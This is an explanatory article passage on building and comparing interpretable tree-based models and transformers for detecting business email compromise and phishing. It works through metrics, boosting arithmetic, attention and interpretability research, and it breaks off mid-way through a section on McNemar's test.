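# Interpretable feature-based models and transformers for detecting fraud and security threats in text

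## The two kinds of detector and what interpretability means

Fraud detection in text means finding messages, advertisements and payment requests meant to deceive or attack someone. Banks, email providers and marketplaces leave much of this work to classifiers, programs that score each case and raise an alert when the score passes a set threshold. Classifiers are commonly used to detect business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment, often without a link or attachment that a scanner could catch. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, cite FBI figures for 2024 of 21,442 complaints and about $2.77 billion in losses, or about $129,000 per complaint.

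Feature-based models and transformers are both used as classifiers to detect fraud and security threats in text. A feature-based model takes measured properties of a case as its inputs, such as the number of payment words. It usually consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors that the earlier trees make together. A transformer is a neural network that takes the text itself as input and represents each piece of it in relation to the others. The usual argument for feature-based models is that people can understand them, and for transformers that they catch more fraud and threats.

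### One email, two inputs

Adjei and Ayivor built one detector of each kind and tested both on the same set of real corporate emails, mostly from the archive of the energy company Enron, and fraudulent emails written by a language model. One fraudulent email got past the feature-based model. Its subject line was "Pmnt for Johns-Deleon" and its whole body was "Sent from my phone", with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e" in "phone".

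The feature-based model, built with the tree software CatBoost, receives 35 numbers instead of those words. Twelve measure persuasion, such as appeals to authority or scarcity; seven measure features such as hedging and emphasis; six measure sentiment; and ten measure structure, such as the share of capital letters and the number of links. An email this short leaves most of them with nothing to measure, which Adjei and Ayivor call feature starvation. For example, a counter that looks for "payment", "invoice" and "wire" does not count "Pmnt". The trees also cannot distinguish this email from any other with the same 35 numbers. Some systems add data on the sender, such as how often an address has written to this employee before, which does not depend on the length of the message.

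The transformer, a small one named DistilBERT, takes up to 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) in order. It receives "Pmnt" in fragments, followed by "for" and a surname. If the training mail held similar phrases, the network can link the pattern to payment requests even if nobody put "Pmnt" on a list. The drawback is that the network turns the email into embeddings, lists of numbers in which a single number usually has no plain meaning. A model of this family also treats a word with one Cyrillic letter as a different word, so Adjei and Ayivor converted look-alike letters back before giving the mail to either model.

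### Counting hits and misses

For the feature-based model, with the threshold at 0.12, Adjei and Ayivor report these counts on 1,586 test emails:

| | Flagged | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent (785) | 784 | 1 |
| Legitimate (801) | 37 | 764 |

The single email in the top right corner is the one about Johns-Deleon. The standard measures all come from this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
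| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | share of real threats that the detector flags | 784 / 785 | 99.9% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are real threats | 784 / 821 | 95.5% |
| False-positive rate | share of legitimate cases that the detector flags | 37 / 801 | 4.6% |
| Base rate | share of all cases that are real threats | 785 / 1,586 | 49.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 784 / (2 × 784 + 37 + 1) | 97.6% |

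The base rate is the most questionable assumption, because real inboxes are not half fraud. If one email in a thousand were fraudulent, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector would flag nearly all of the 100 frauds in 100,000 emails, along with about 4,600 legitimate messages. Precision would fall from 95.5% to about 2%.

A detector can also reach high recall by flagging most cases. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted credit files into risky and safe. It found 80 to 84% of the risky files by labelling around four in five of all files as risky. Its accuracy, the share of all files it labelled correctly, was 50.7%, about the same as random guessing.

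AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating AUC requires the scores themselves, so it can't be done from a single table of counts. AUC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many alerts a team will face. Adjei and Ayivor report an AUC of 0.986 for the CatBoost model.

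Elsewhere, the paper reports a recall of 93.8% and a precision of 93.9% for CatBoost. On the same 1,586 emails, that means 49 missed frauds and 48 false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot turn those figures into the 1 and 37 above, because a lower threshold flags more emails of both kinds and so cannot reduce misses and false alarms together. The two sets of results must come from different scores, so the table is useful for learning the arithmetic but should not count as a measurement of CatBoost's performance.

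### Three things called interpretable

Adjei and Ayivor rate the interpretability of CatBoost as "high (via SHAP values)". SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs after the model has produced it. Whether that makes CatBoost interpretable depends on which of three different things a person means by the word.

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can read and check its own calculation. Such a model is called interpretable by design. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example, a five-line scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other three lines add points for past arrests. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. A machine-learning algorithm chose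 the lines and the points, but a person can calculate the score by hand and identify any line they think is wrong.

The CatBoost model has 545 trees, each up to eight questions deep. Every question is simple ("is the share of capitals above this value?"), but to follow one email through the model a reader would have to answer as many as 4,360 of them and add up 545 numbers. To know how the model treats emails in general, the reader would need the contents of up to 256 end points per tree, nearly 140,000 in all. The inputs have names, but the calculation is too long for anyone to read. In practice, people get a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method computes afterwards. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, accordingly class gradient-boosted trees and neural networks as black boxes, and single decision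 trees and linear models as white boxes. They complain that some security papers call a method interpretable when it only explains a black box. They also note that replacing the feature names with integers makes a readable model unreadable.

The depth of the trees affects interpretability more than their number does. If each tree uses only one feature, the sum of the trees reduces to one curve per feature, which a person can inspect. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places such additive models in the same family as scorecards and recommends boosted single-split trees as a way to fit them. Deeper trees are harder to interpret because they combine features. In a tree eight splits deep, the effect of one feature can depend on seven others.

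The loosest meaning of interpretability is a written rationale. A prompted language model classifies cases from plain-language instructions, without training on labelled cases, and can also write a paragraph explaining why an email looks fraudulent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the plausibility of such text, or how convincing it seems, from its faithfulness, or how well it reflects the process behind the decision. It describes rationales as highly plausible but questionably faithful. The model writes the rationale by the same process that produces the answer, with no special access to how it reached that answer.

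Rationales can still help predict a model's decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales from 18 language models. Other models saw one of a model's decisions and predicted its decision on a slightly different case, with and without the rationale. The rationales closed 11 to 37% of the gap between predictions made without them and perfect accuracy. But 5 to 15% of the rationales were misleading enough that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it steered the car into the men.

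A better-looking explanation does not reliably mean that the explanation is more faithful or the model more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt that brought models' explanations closer to human reasoning but made them less faithful. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) reports that two Llama models whose explanations drew on the same words as their verdicts got only 40% and 30% of phishing emails right, while a less consistent model, Wizard 7B, got 80% right.

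### Does accuracy cost readability?

Many researchers hold that more accurate models are harder to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes this as a general tendency across families of models. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a second security review, makes the narrower but more relevant claim that complex deep networks often outperform simpler models on raw data such as system logs.

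Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. People who cite this argument tend to omit that it concerns structured data with meaningful features. On such data, Rudin says, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and starting again. In Florida, three if-then rules on age, sex and past offences matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin hypothesizes that simple models can do this well because a finite dataset usually admits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes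 a simple one.

The other half of the argument is that post-hoc explanations can mislead. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, its user doesn't know which 10% of cases to distrust. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on inputs the model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

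Later studies on tabular data have measured the gap but have not settled the dispute. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets, against 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. They read this as leaning against Rudin, but it could as easily be read in Rudin's favor. The additive model ranks 10 pairs in 100 wrongly and the black boxes about 8, and whether that difference is large depends on how much harm a wrong ranking does. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites one comparison, on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, that found a limited penalty for readable models and another, on public policy, that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods for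 building readable models on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train.

Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm matters for raw inputs such as pixels and sound. Email text is also raw until someone decides what to count in it, so we need evidence from text specifically. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, compared classifiers on 600 test emails, half of them spam. Three of the models took word weights as inputs. A word's weight is higher when the word is frequent in one email and rare in others.

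| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single decision tree on word weights | 92.7% | 44 |
| 200 boosted trees on word weights | 96.3% | 22 |
| If-then rules on word weights | 97.0% | 18 |
| Short tree of yes/no questions, answered by a language model (average of four) | 99.0% | 6 |
| BERT, a transformer trained on the task | 99.5% | 3 |

The boosted trees were less readable than the rules and did slightly worse. The rules still made six times as many errors as BERT, and they are readable only in a limited sense. Grari and colleagues point out that a person learns little from a condition on the numerical weight of a word, and that their single trees split on words like "our" and "any". The tree of questions comes closest to what Rudin asks for. Its path is in plain English, but a language model answers each question, and how it reaches those answers is opaque.

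Butler and colleagues split the work in a similar way, with a language model answering ten yes/no questions and a logistic regression weighing the answers. On news topics, this method scored 81.3%, compared with 89.7% when the same language model classified the text directly. It scored higher than direct classification on emotions in online comments (41.0% to 38.7%) and on the credit files (69.0% to 50.7%). Each test split held about 100 cases, so the difference on emotions is only two or three comments.

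People who think accuracy requires opacity would have to show that, for fraud in text, a transformer beats the best interpretable model from a serious attempt to build one, on the same messages and at a false-positive rate an organisation could accept. The transformer would also have to keep its lead on mail from other sources. When the legitimate mail dates from 2001 and a language model wrote the fraud, a classifier can score well by distinguishing old prose from new. This is a shortcut, meaning a cue that separates the classes in a dataset but has nothing to do with the threat.

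Supporters of Rudin's position would have to show that a short list of named features keeps the information that reveals fraud, in messages like the one about Johns-Deleon as well as in wordy ones, and that the model using those features is short enough to read. A victory of 545 boosted trees over DistilBERT would not show this, because Rudin lists boosted trees among the complex models. That comparison would test the value of named features without testing a readable model. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to also report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would produce the missing evidence.

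### Who wants the explanation

Suppose the detector had flagged the Johns-Deleon email. The analyst on duty has a few minutes to decide whether to release it and wants to know what to check. The analyst may also get information that the model cannot, for example by phoning the supplier. Rudin points out that a person using a black box cannot see what has already gone into a score, and so cannot judge how much new information should change the score.

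A model developer cares more about patterns across thousands of emails than about any single one, and most of all about whether the model relies on a shortcut. Rudin describes an X-ray classifier that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the machine that took the picture rather than the patient's condition.

An auditor wants to know whether the model follows its documented logic in every case, not just in the examples shown. Grari and colleagues add contestability, the ability to challenge a decision by disputing the conditions it relies on. A scorecard shows those conditions directly, while a list of SHAP values for one alert applies only to that alert.

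A customer whose payment the system has blocked wants to know why and what they can do about it. In American consumer lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain adverse decisions, as Butler and colleagues note. Even a long model can meet this need. If it refuses a loan whenever any one of several hundred rules applies, the lender only has to show the applicant the rule that applied. Advising the applicant on what to change is harder. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" may be true even if a different change would be easier for that applicant.

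Explanations that help customers can also help criminals. Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries among the users of explanations, and warn that they use them much as analysts do, but with the opposite intent. Rudin doubts that secrecy is the answer, because a system people can game was probably badly designed, and raising one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This argument suits lending better than email, since a fraudster who learns that "payment" raises an email's fraud score can write "Pmnt" instead without becoming more honest.

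## Building a tree model and a transformer for the same text

A fraudster who writes "Pmnt" instead of "payment" can evade a model that counts only the correct spelling. People choose most of the features in a feature-based model, and the trees work with the resulting numbers, whereas a transformer learns most of its features during training. The two models are otherwise similar in that both start with a rough guess and repeatedly correct it using the same measure of error.

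### From email to numbers

The first step is to clean the text. Adjei and Ayivor disguised words in 30% of their fraudulent emails with invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Their program deletes the invisible characters and uses a table to replace the look-alikes with ordinary letters. Keyword counters depend heavily on this step, because "bank" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" no longer matches the keyword. The table only covers substitutions that somebody has entered, and no table of letters will turn "Pmnt" into "payment". Cleaning can also remove evidence. A Cyrillic letter in an English word is itself suspicious, so it makes sense to count the replacements as a feature.

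The simplest way to turn the cleaned words into numbers is to give every word in the training mail its own column and enter how often each email contains it. Raw counts are highest for words like "the", so many systems instead use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), the kind of word weight that Grari and colleagues gave their boosted trees:

TF-IDF = (occurrences of the word in the email ÷ words in the email) × ln(N ÷ n)

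Here N is the number of emails in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 400 of 10,000 emails contain "invoice" and 9,900 contain "the". In a 100-word email, two occurrences of "invoice" give 0.02 × ln(25), or 0.064. Six occurrences of "the" give 0.06 × ln(1.01), or 0.0006. The exact formula varies between software packages.

The resulting table often has tens of thousands of columns, and almost every entry in a row is zero. A column can also stand for an n-gram, a run of n words or characters, such as the pair "wire transfer" or the fragment "mnt". A word that never occurred in the training mail has no column, so it does not affect the model's prediction.

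Measures of style and structure take more thought. Adjei and Ayivor's 35 features include a "Smiling Assassin Score", meant to catch emails that are both polite and urgent:

ψ = σ(α × positive sentiment × ln(1 + β × share of urgent words))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. Because sentiment and urgency are multiplied together, an email with only one of them scores 0.5, and the score rises only when both are present. Removing the feature lowered CatBoost's F1 only from 93.8% to 93.7%. One likely reason is that a tree can already combine politeness and urgency by splitting first on one and then on the other.

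A program can also generate style features in bulk. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) did this in *StylOch at PAN* to detect text written by language models, a task similar enough to fraud detection to be informative. Their software labels each word with its dictionary form, its part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. It then calculates the frequency of each label and of runs of up to three dictionary forms or four parts of speech. This produced 4,594 columns for about 564,000 texts, and LightGBM built trees from them. A fixed list of 195 features, which would have been easier to interpret, consistently scored lower. The full set averaged 0.897 across five evaluation measures, below the 0.922 of a plain TF-IDF baseline. Ochab and colleagues mention that stray spaces helped them separate human from machine text in earlier work. Those spaces might be human typing errors,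 or they might come from how the files were processed. If they came from processing, a model that used them would be relying on a shortcut, even though the column had a clear name.

Sender data does not depend on a message's wording. BEC-Guard, a commercially used system that Adjei and Ayivor cite, uses statistics on past communication within an organisation. This approach is weak against a criminal who has taken over a supplier's real account, because the criminal inherits the account's history.

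Information about people is not always as useful as information about who writes to whom. The survey *Phishing Mitigation Techniques* (2021) describes a detector for targeted phishing at 14 international organisations. The detector reached 98.28% accuracy with email features alone and 97.76% when features from LinkedIn profiles were added.

### Growing the trees

Once each email is a row of numbers, gradient boosting can begin. Friedman (2001) introduced the general method in *Greedy Function Approximation*, and Chen (2024) works through the two-class version in *Understanding Gradient Boosting Classifier*. The model keeps a running score for each email in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of fraud. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. However much the trees add to or subtract from the log-odds, p stays between 0 and 1.

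1. Give every training email the same starting log-odds. Chen starts at 0, while Friedman starts at the log-odds of the base rate in the training data.
2. Calculate each email's residual, y − p, where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate mail.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals, so that emails with similar residuals tend to land in the same leaf (an end point of the tree).
4. Give each leaf the value Σ(y − p) ÷ Σp(1 − p), summing over the emails in it. Multiply the value by a learning rate, such as 0.1, add the result to the log-odds of those emails, and return to step 2.

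Here is one round with four invented emails, starting from p = 0.5. The tree splits once, on whether an email contains at least two payment words.

| Email | Payment words | y | Residual | Leaf value | New log-odds | New p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wire the payment for this invoice today" | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| "New bank account for your payment" | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
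| "Your invoice is attached" | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| "Lunch at noon?" | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The leaf with both frauds gets the value (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, this adds 0.2 to the log-odds and raises the probability of fraud from 50% to about 55%. In the second round, the frauds' residuals shrink to 0.45, the leaf value is 1.82, and the probability reaches 59%. After ten rounds with the same split, it is 82%. A leaf with one fraud and one legitimate email would have started at zero because the residuals cancel.

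The formula for the leaf value comes from the log loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. An email's log loss is −ln(p) if it is fraudulent and −ln(1 − p) if it is legitimate, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. The ideal leaf value minimizes the total loss of the leaf's emails. Chen shows that the equation for this value has no convenient solution, because the value sits inside a separate logistic function for each email. The algorithm therefore approximates the loss by a parabola, whose lowest point is at Σ(y − p) ÷ Σp(1 − p). In a leaf that contains only frauds, the exact solution would be infinite, since the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. The approximation gives 2, which the learning rate reduces to 0.2.

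When fraud is rare, the formula makes larger corrections. If one email in a thousand is fraudulent and every email starts at that base rate, the starting log-odds are about −6.9. A leaf with a single fraud then gets the value 0.999 ÷ 0.000999, or 1,000. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, the model would become practically certain of fraud from one email. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) prevents this by adding a penalty λ to the denominator. With λ = 1, the leaf's value drops to about 1, and at the same learning rate the estimated probability barely moves from 0.1%. A leaf with 50 frauds gets a value of about 48, and the probability rises to 10%. The penalty therefore makes the size of a correction depend on how many cases support it.

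XGBoost uses the same quantities to choose its splits. For each side of a possible split, it squares the sum of the residuals and divides by Σp(1 − p) + λ. It adds the two results, subtracts the same figure for both sides combined, and halves the result. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. In the example above, with λ = 1 and no penalty, the split on two payment words scores 0.67. A split on the word "wire", which would separate the first fraud from the other three emails, scores 0.17. In its exact mode, XGBoost tries every threshold on every feature and keeps the best split. For very large datasets, it tries only a selection of thresholds.

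It also suits TF-IDF tables. Each split has a default direction, learned from the data, for rows with a missing value, and the user can have zeros treated as missing. The software then only has to process the entries that are present.

Friedman tested learning rates in a simulation with 5,000 training cases. Reducing the rate from 1 to 0.06 cut the lowest error from 11.1% to 9.4% but increased the number of trees from 436 to 994. Friedman acknowledged that the reason for the improvement was unclear. The learning rate of 0.078 in Adjei and Ayivor's study partly explains why CatBoost needed 545 trees.

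In the same simulation, at a learning rate of 1, the log loss on new cases was lowest after 20 trees and then rose, while the error rate kept falling for hundreds of trees. A model's probabilities can therefore become less reliable even as it classifies more cases correctly at a 50% cutoff, which matters to anyone who will set a threshold on the scores.

### From email to tokens

DistilBERT first represents each token of the email as an embedding of 768 numbers that depends only on the token and its position, so "pay" at a given position starts with the same embedding in every email. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, then mixes in information from the other tokens.

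For each token, the network calculates three further lists of numbers, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the email by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The higher the result, the more of that other token's value goes into the new embedding. For all tokens at once, the calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

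Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the sentence "Do not pay today", the scores for "pay" might be 0 with "do", 2 with "not", 1 with itself and 0 with "today". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 8%, 61%, 22% and 8%. Most of the new embedding of "pay" therefore comes from "not", so it differs from the embedding of "pay" in "Do pay today". A word counter counts "pay" once in each sentence. DistilBERT does twelve such calculations in parallel in each of its six layers, so later layers compare tokens whose embeddings already include information from the surrounding text.

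To classify the email, developers add a classification head. In its simplest form, this takes the final embedding of a special token at the start of the email, multiplies each of its 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is again a log-odds, which the same function σ turns into a probability of fraud.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the whole network on labelled emails. It usually uses the same log loss as boosting, so the correction at the output is the same residual, y − p. Boosting responds to this residual by adding one tree and leaving the existing trees unchanged, while fine-tuning works backwards through the network, calculates how much each of its roughly 66 million weights contributed to the error, and changes all of them slightly.

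The network also first learns from a large body of general text by predicting hidden words. "Payment" and "remittance" occur in similar contexts, so they get similar embeddings before the network processes any fraudulent emails. This is why Adjei and Ayivor could fine-tune DistilBERT with only 6,404 emails. Trees trained on keyword counts have no such pretraining, and their only prior information about words comes from the lists that people give them.

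Attention requires much more computation as text gets longer, because every token is compared with every other. An email of 512 tokens needs about 262,000 comparisons for each attention calculation, and doubling the length quadruples the number. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or somewhere under 400 English words, and Adjei and Ayivor cut off any text beyond that limit. Their model would therefore not process a payment request at the bottom of a long email, whereas a keyword counter can process an email of any length.

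Newer transformers accept thousands of tokens. Older ones accept fewer, so developers can remove quoted replies from a long email, or split the email into pieces and keep the highest score. Splitting gives a long legitimate email more chances to set off a false alarm.

### When word order matters

"Change the account before you pay the invoice" is how a criminal redirects a payment, while "Pay the invoice before you change the account" could be routine advice from a colleague. Both emails contain the same words, so their word counts and TF-IDF values are identical, and no classifier given only these values can tell them apart.

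Negation causes a similar problem. A bank's warning that it will never ask customers to confirm a password contains most of the same words as an email that asks them to confirm one. Paraphrase causes the opposite problem. "Could you settle something with our vendor before I land?" is a request for money, but it contains none of the obvious payment words.

Counting longer runs of words recovers some of this. The two sentences about the invoice differ in a few word pairs, such as "you pay" and "you change". Ochab and colleagues also count pairs of words linked by grammar, even when other words separate them. But each pair is much rarer than the words in it, so the model needs far more examples to learn what the pair indicates. Paraphrases are harder still, because a criminal can always choose a phrase that the model has no column for.

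Whether a fraud task needs more than word and link features depends on how similar the fraudulent and legitimate messages are. Bulk phishing often reuses templates and includes suspicious links, so those features may be enough. Business email compromise is harder to detect because the criminal imitates ordinary requests, and the fraudulent message may differ in who is to pay whom and in what order.

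Even so, a dataset about business email compromise may not test whether a model uses word order. On Adjei and Ayivor's emails, a linear model on TF-IDF came within about 0.1 points of DistilBERT's F1, so word order could add almost nothing. One possible reason is that a model could use a shortcut, separating the classes by telling old prose from new.

A transformer also does not always use everything it can represent. Adjei and Ayivor's illustration of DistilBERT's attention shows high weights on "wire", "payment", "account" and "immediately", which any keyword list would include. An easy check is to shuffle the words of the test emails and classify them again. If the results hardly change, the model is mostly counting words, with more computation than that requires. A large drop in performance is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is also unlike anything in the model's training data.

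### Models in between

The simplest alternative to both is a linear model on TF-IDF, usually logistic regression. It gives each word one weight, multiplies it by the word's TF-IDF value and adds up the results to get the log-odds. The whole calculation for one email fits on a page, and anyone can look up the weight of "invoice". The full model is harder to read because it has tens of thousands of weights, many of them on words that mean little alone. Training also splits weight arbitrarily among words that often occur together, so a small weight on "transfer" may only mean that "wire" has a large one.

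Adjei and Ayivor also tried a linear model on character sequences. Such a model can pick up "Pmnt" from its fragments if they appeared in the training mail, but a person learns even less from a weight on "mnt" than from a weight on a word.

An explainable boosting machine keeps named features and allows more flexible relationships. It is an additive model made of boosted trees that each use only one feature, so it estimates the log-odds as a sum of separate functions:

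log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The algorithm fits trees to one feature at a time, at a low learning rate, and adds up each feature's trees to form a curve. The curve for link length, for example, might be flat for short links and then rise steeply, which a single weight in a linear model cannot express. Some versions add a few functions of two features, which a person can inspect as heat maps.

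Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023), in *Explaining Phishing Attacks*, chose this kind of model for a tool that warns email users and gives a reason. They collected over 140 features from earlier studies and dropped those that took too long to compute or could not be explained to a layperson. They merged the remaining 66 into 18, including misspelled words, the age of the linked domain, and whether a link leads somewhere other than the address it displays. They tested seven models on 2,962 legitimate and 1,452 phishing emails, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest.

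| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable boosting machine | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Random forest (many trees, trained separately) | 98.9% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Single decision tree | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Logistic regression | 96.4% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Better of two neural networks | 85.7% | 91.1% | 87.6% |

The explainable boosting machine missed about 33 phishing emails and the random forest about 46, but the random forest raised fewer false alarms, about 15 compared with 24. The two performed almost equally, so Greco and colleagues had good reason to choose the explainable boosting machine, which a person can inspect. The lead over logistic regression suggests that curves fit these features considerably better than straight lines.

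The study provides little evidence for choosing between trees and transformers. It included no standard gradient-boosted trees, and its neural networks received the same 18 numbers as the other models instead of the text. The emails were also old, from a public collection dating back to 2008, and each contained at least one link. Thirteen of the 18 features describe that link, so they would have nothing to measure in the email about Johns-Deleon, which had none.

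Developers can also train trees on a transformer's embeddings of the text. The trees are still fast, and developers can calculate the embeddings once, store them, and retrain the trees on an ordinary processor whenever new labels arrive. The trees can also use other inputs, such as sender history. However, the embedding inputs have no meaningful names. A split might depend on whether the 212th number in the embedding is above 0.31, and nobody can say what that number measures. A post-hoc explanation would only divide the score among such numbers.

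The speed gain is also limited to the trees, because each new email still has to go through the transformer first. In Adjei and Ayivor's timings, DistilBERT took 7.4 milliseconds per email on a graphics processor, while CatBoost took 0.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. An organisation that chooses this design will therefore get only part of the speed and interpretability that trees offer on their own.

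### Recovering names from a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that is meant to turn an embedding into inputs that people can label. It converts the embedding into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of too many nonzero numbers at once. A single number in an embedding tends to respond to several unrelated things, while a number in the longer list more often responds to just one, such as a particular word or piece of formatting.

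Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a classifier on such features. Like Ochab and colleagues, they were looking for text written by language models, not fraud. They used Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of four layers. The classifier receives each feature's strongest response anywhere in the document.

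A second language model compared passages in which each feature was strong, weak or absent, then described the feature in 20 words or fewer. To test each description, the model used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond in 50 documents. In the stricter version of the detector, Dugan and colleagues kept only features whose predicted and real responses correlated at 0.7 or better. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They tuned the penalty so that a typical document would have 30 to 100 active features, few enough for a person to go through.

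They also replaced the logistic regression with XGBoost to test whether the features needed to be combined. For comparison, they ran both classifiers on more than 930 conventional style features, such as punctuation and parts of speech. The table gives F1 on texts from the training data's sources and on a test set from different sources. The table's sparse features come from the original Gemma, with autoencoders adapted to the training texts.

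| Model | F1, same sources | F1, different sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style features, logistic regression | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| Style features, XGBoost | 87.1% | 70.1% |
| Sparse features, logistic regression | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Sparse features, XGBoost | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned with a classification head | 98.0% | 75.2% |

On familiar sources, XGBoost improved results by nine points with the style features and by less than three with the sparse ones. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the sparse features mostly work additively, while the style features need to be combined to be of much use. This suggests that the need for deep trees depends partly on the quality of the features. With good features, a linear model that people can check may perform almost as well. On different sources, XGBoost lowered F1 with both feature sets, although with the style features it raised recall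 at a 5% false-positive rate from 34% to 54%.

The fine-tuned network was the best model on familiar sources but scored 23 points lower on unfamiliar ones. When Dugan and colleagues took their sparse features from this network instead of the original one, the resulting detector also fell to 75.4%. Turning a network's embeddings into named features does not correct the network's poor performance on unfamiliar sources.

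The feature names are not always accurate. Dugan and colleagues wrote exact search patterns for some of the descriptions, and about half matched their features almost perfectly. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. For instance, a feature that responds to a word only after a certain other word may get a description that omits the other word. In another test, a language model rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time. For the detector in the table, the effect on the score correlated with the feature's calculated importance at 0.54 on texts of many kinds and at 0.80 on academic peer reviews.

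A clear description can also show that a feature does not belong in the model. Among the most influential features in one version were HTML attributes and standard wording from software licences. An auditor can ask for such a feature to be removed, which is not possible with an unlabelled number in an embedding. The approach is promising for fraud but has not been tested on it. It also requires running a two-billion-parameter model, about 30 times the size of DistilBERT, on every message before a logistic regression combines a few dozen feature values.

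## Comparing the models on the same messages

Adjei and Ayivor conclude that CatBoost offers "near-equivalent security" to DistilBERT. Any two detectors disagree about some emails, so this claim means little without a limit on how large a difference still counts as equivalent.

### What counts as a match

A feature-based model matches a transformer if their recall differs by no more than a margin set in advance. The comparison uses the same messages and the same false-positive rate for both models, with a paired test to account for chance.

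The margin depends on what an organisation can tolerate. If it receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year, a margin of two percentage points means accepting up to 20 more missed frauds annually, perhaps in return for a model its auditors can read. The organisation has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any gap can look small afterwards.

*CT0* (2026), a paper about a language model for security work, shows why models have to be compared at the same false-positive rate. On 1,000 test emails, a system built on the language model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of legitimate emails let through) of 92.9%. A simple check of web domains and hosting, with no neural network, reached 91.8%. The language-model system found 92.6% of the phishing and flagged 6.8% of the legitimate mail, while the simple check found 83.8% and flagged 0.2%. At those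 rates, 100,000 legitimate emails would produce 6,800 false alarms from the language-model system and 200 from the simple check. A fair comparison would raise the language-model system's threshold until it also flagged only 0.2% of legitimate mail, then measure how much phishing it still found.

The paired test deals with luck in the choice of test emails. McNemar's test, the usual one, ignores every case that both models got right or both got wrong, and uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of cases that only the trees got wrong, and c the number that only the transformer got wrong, then:

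χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

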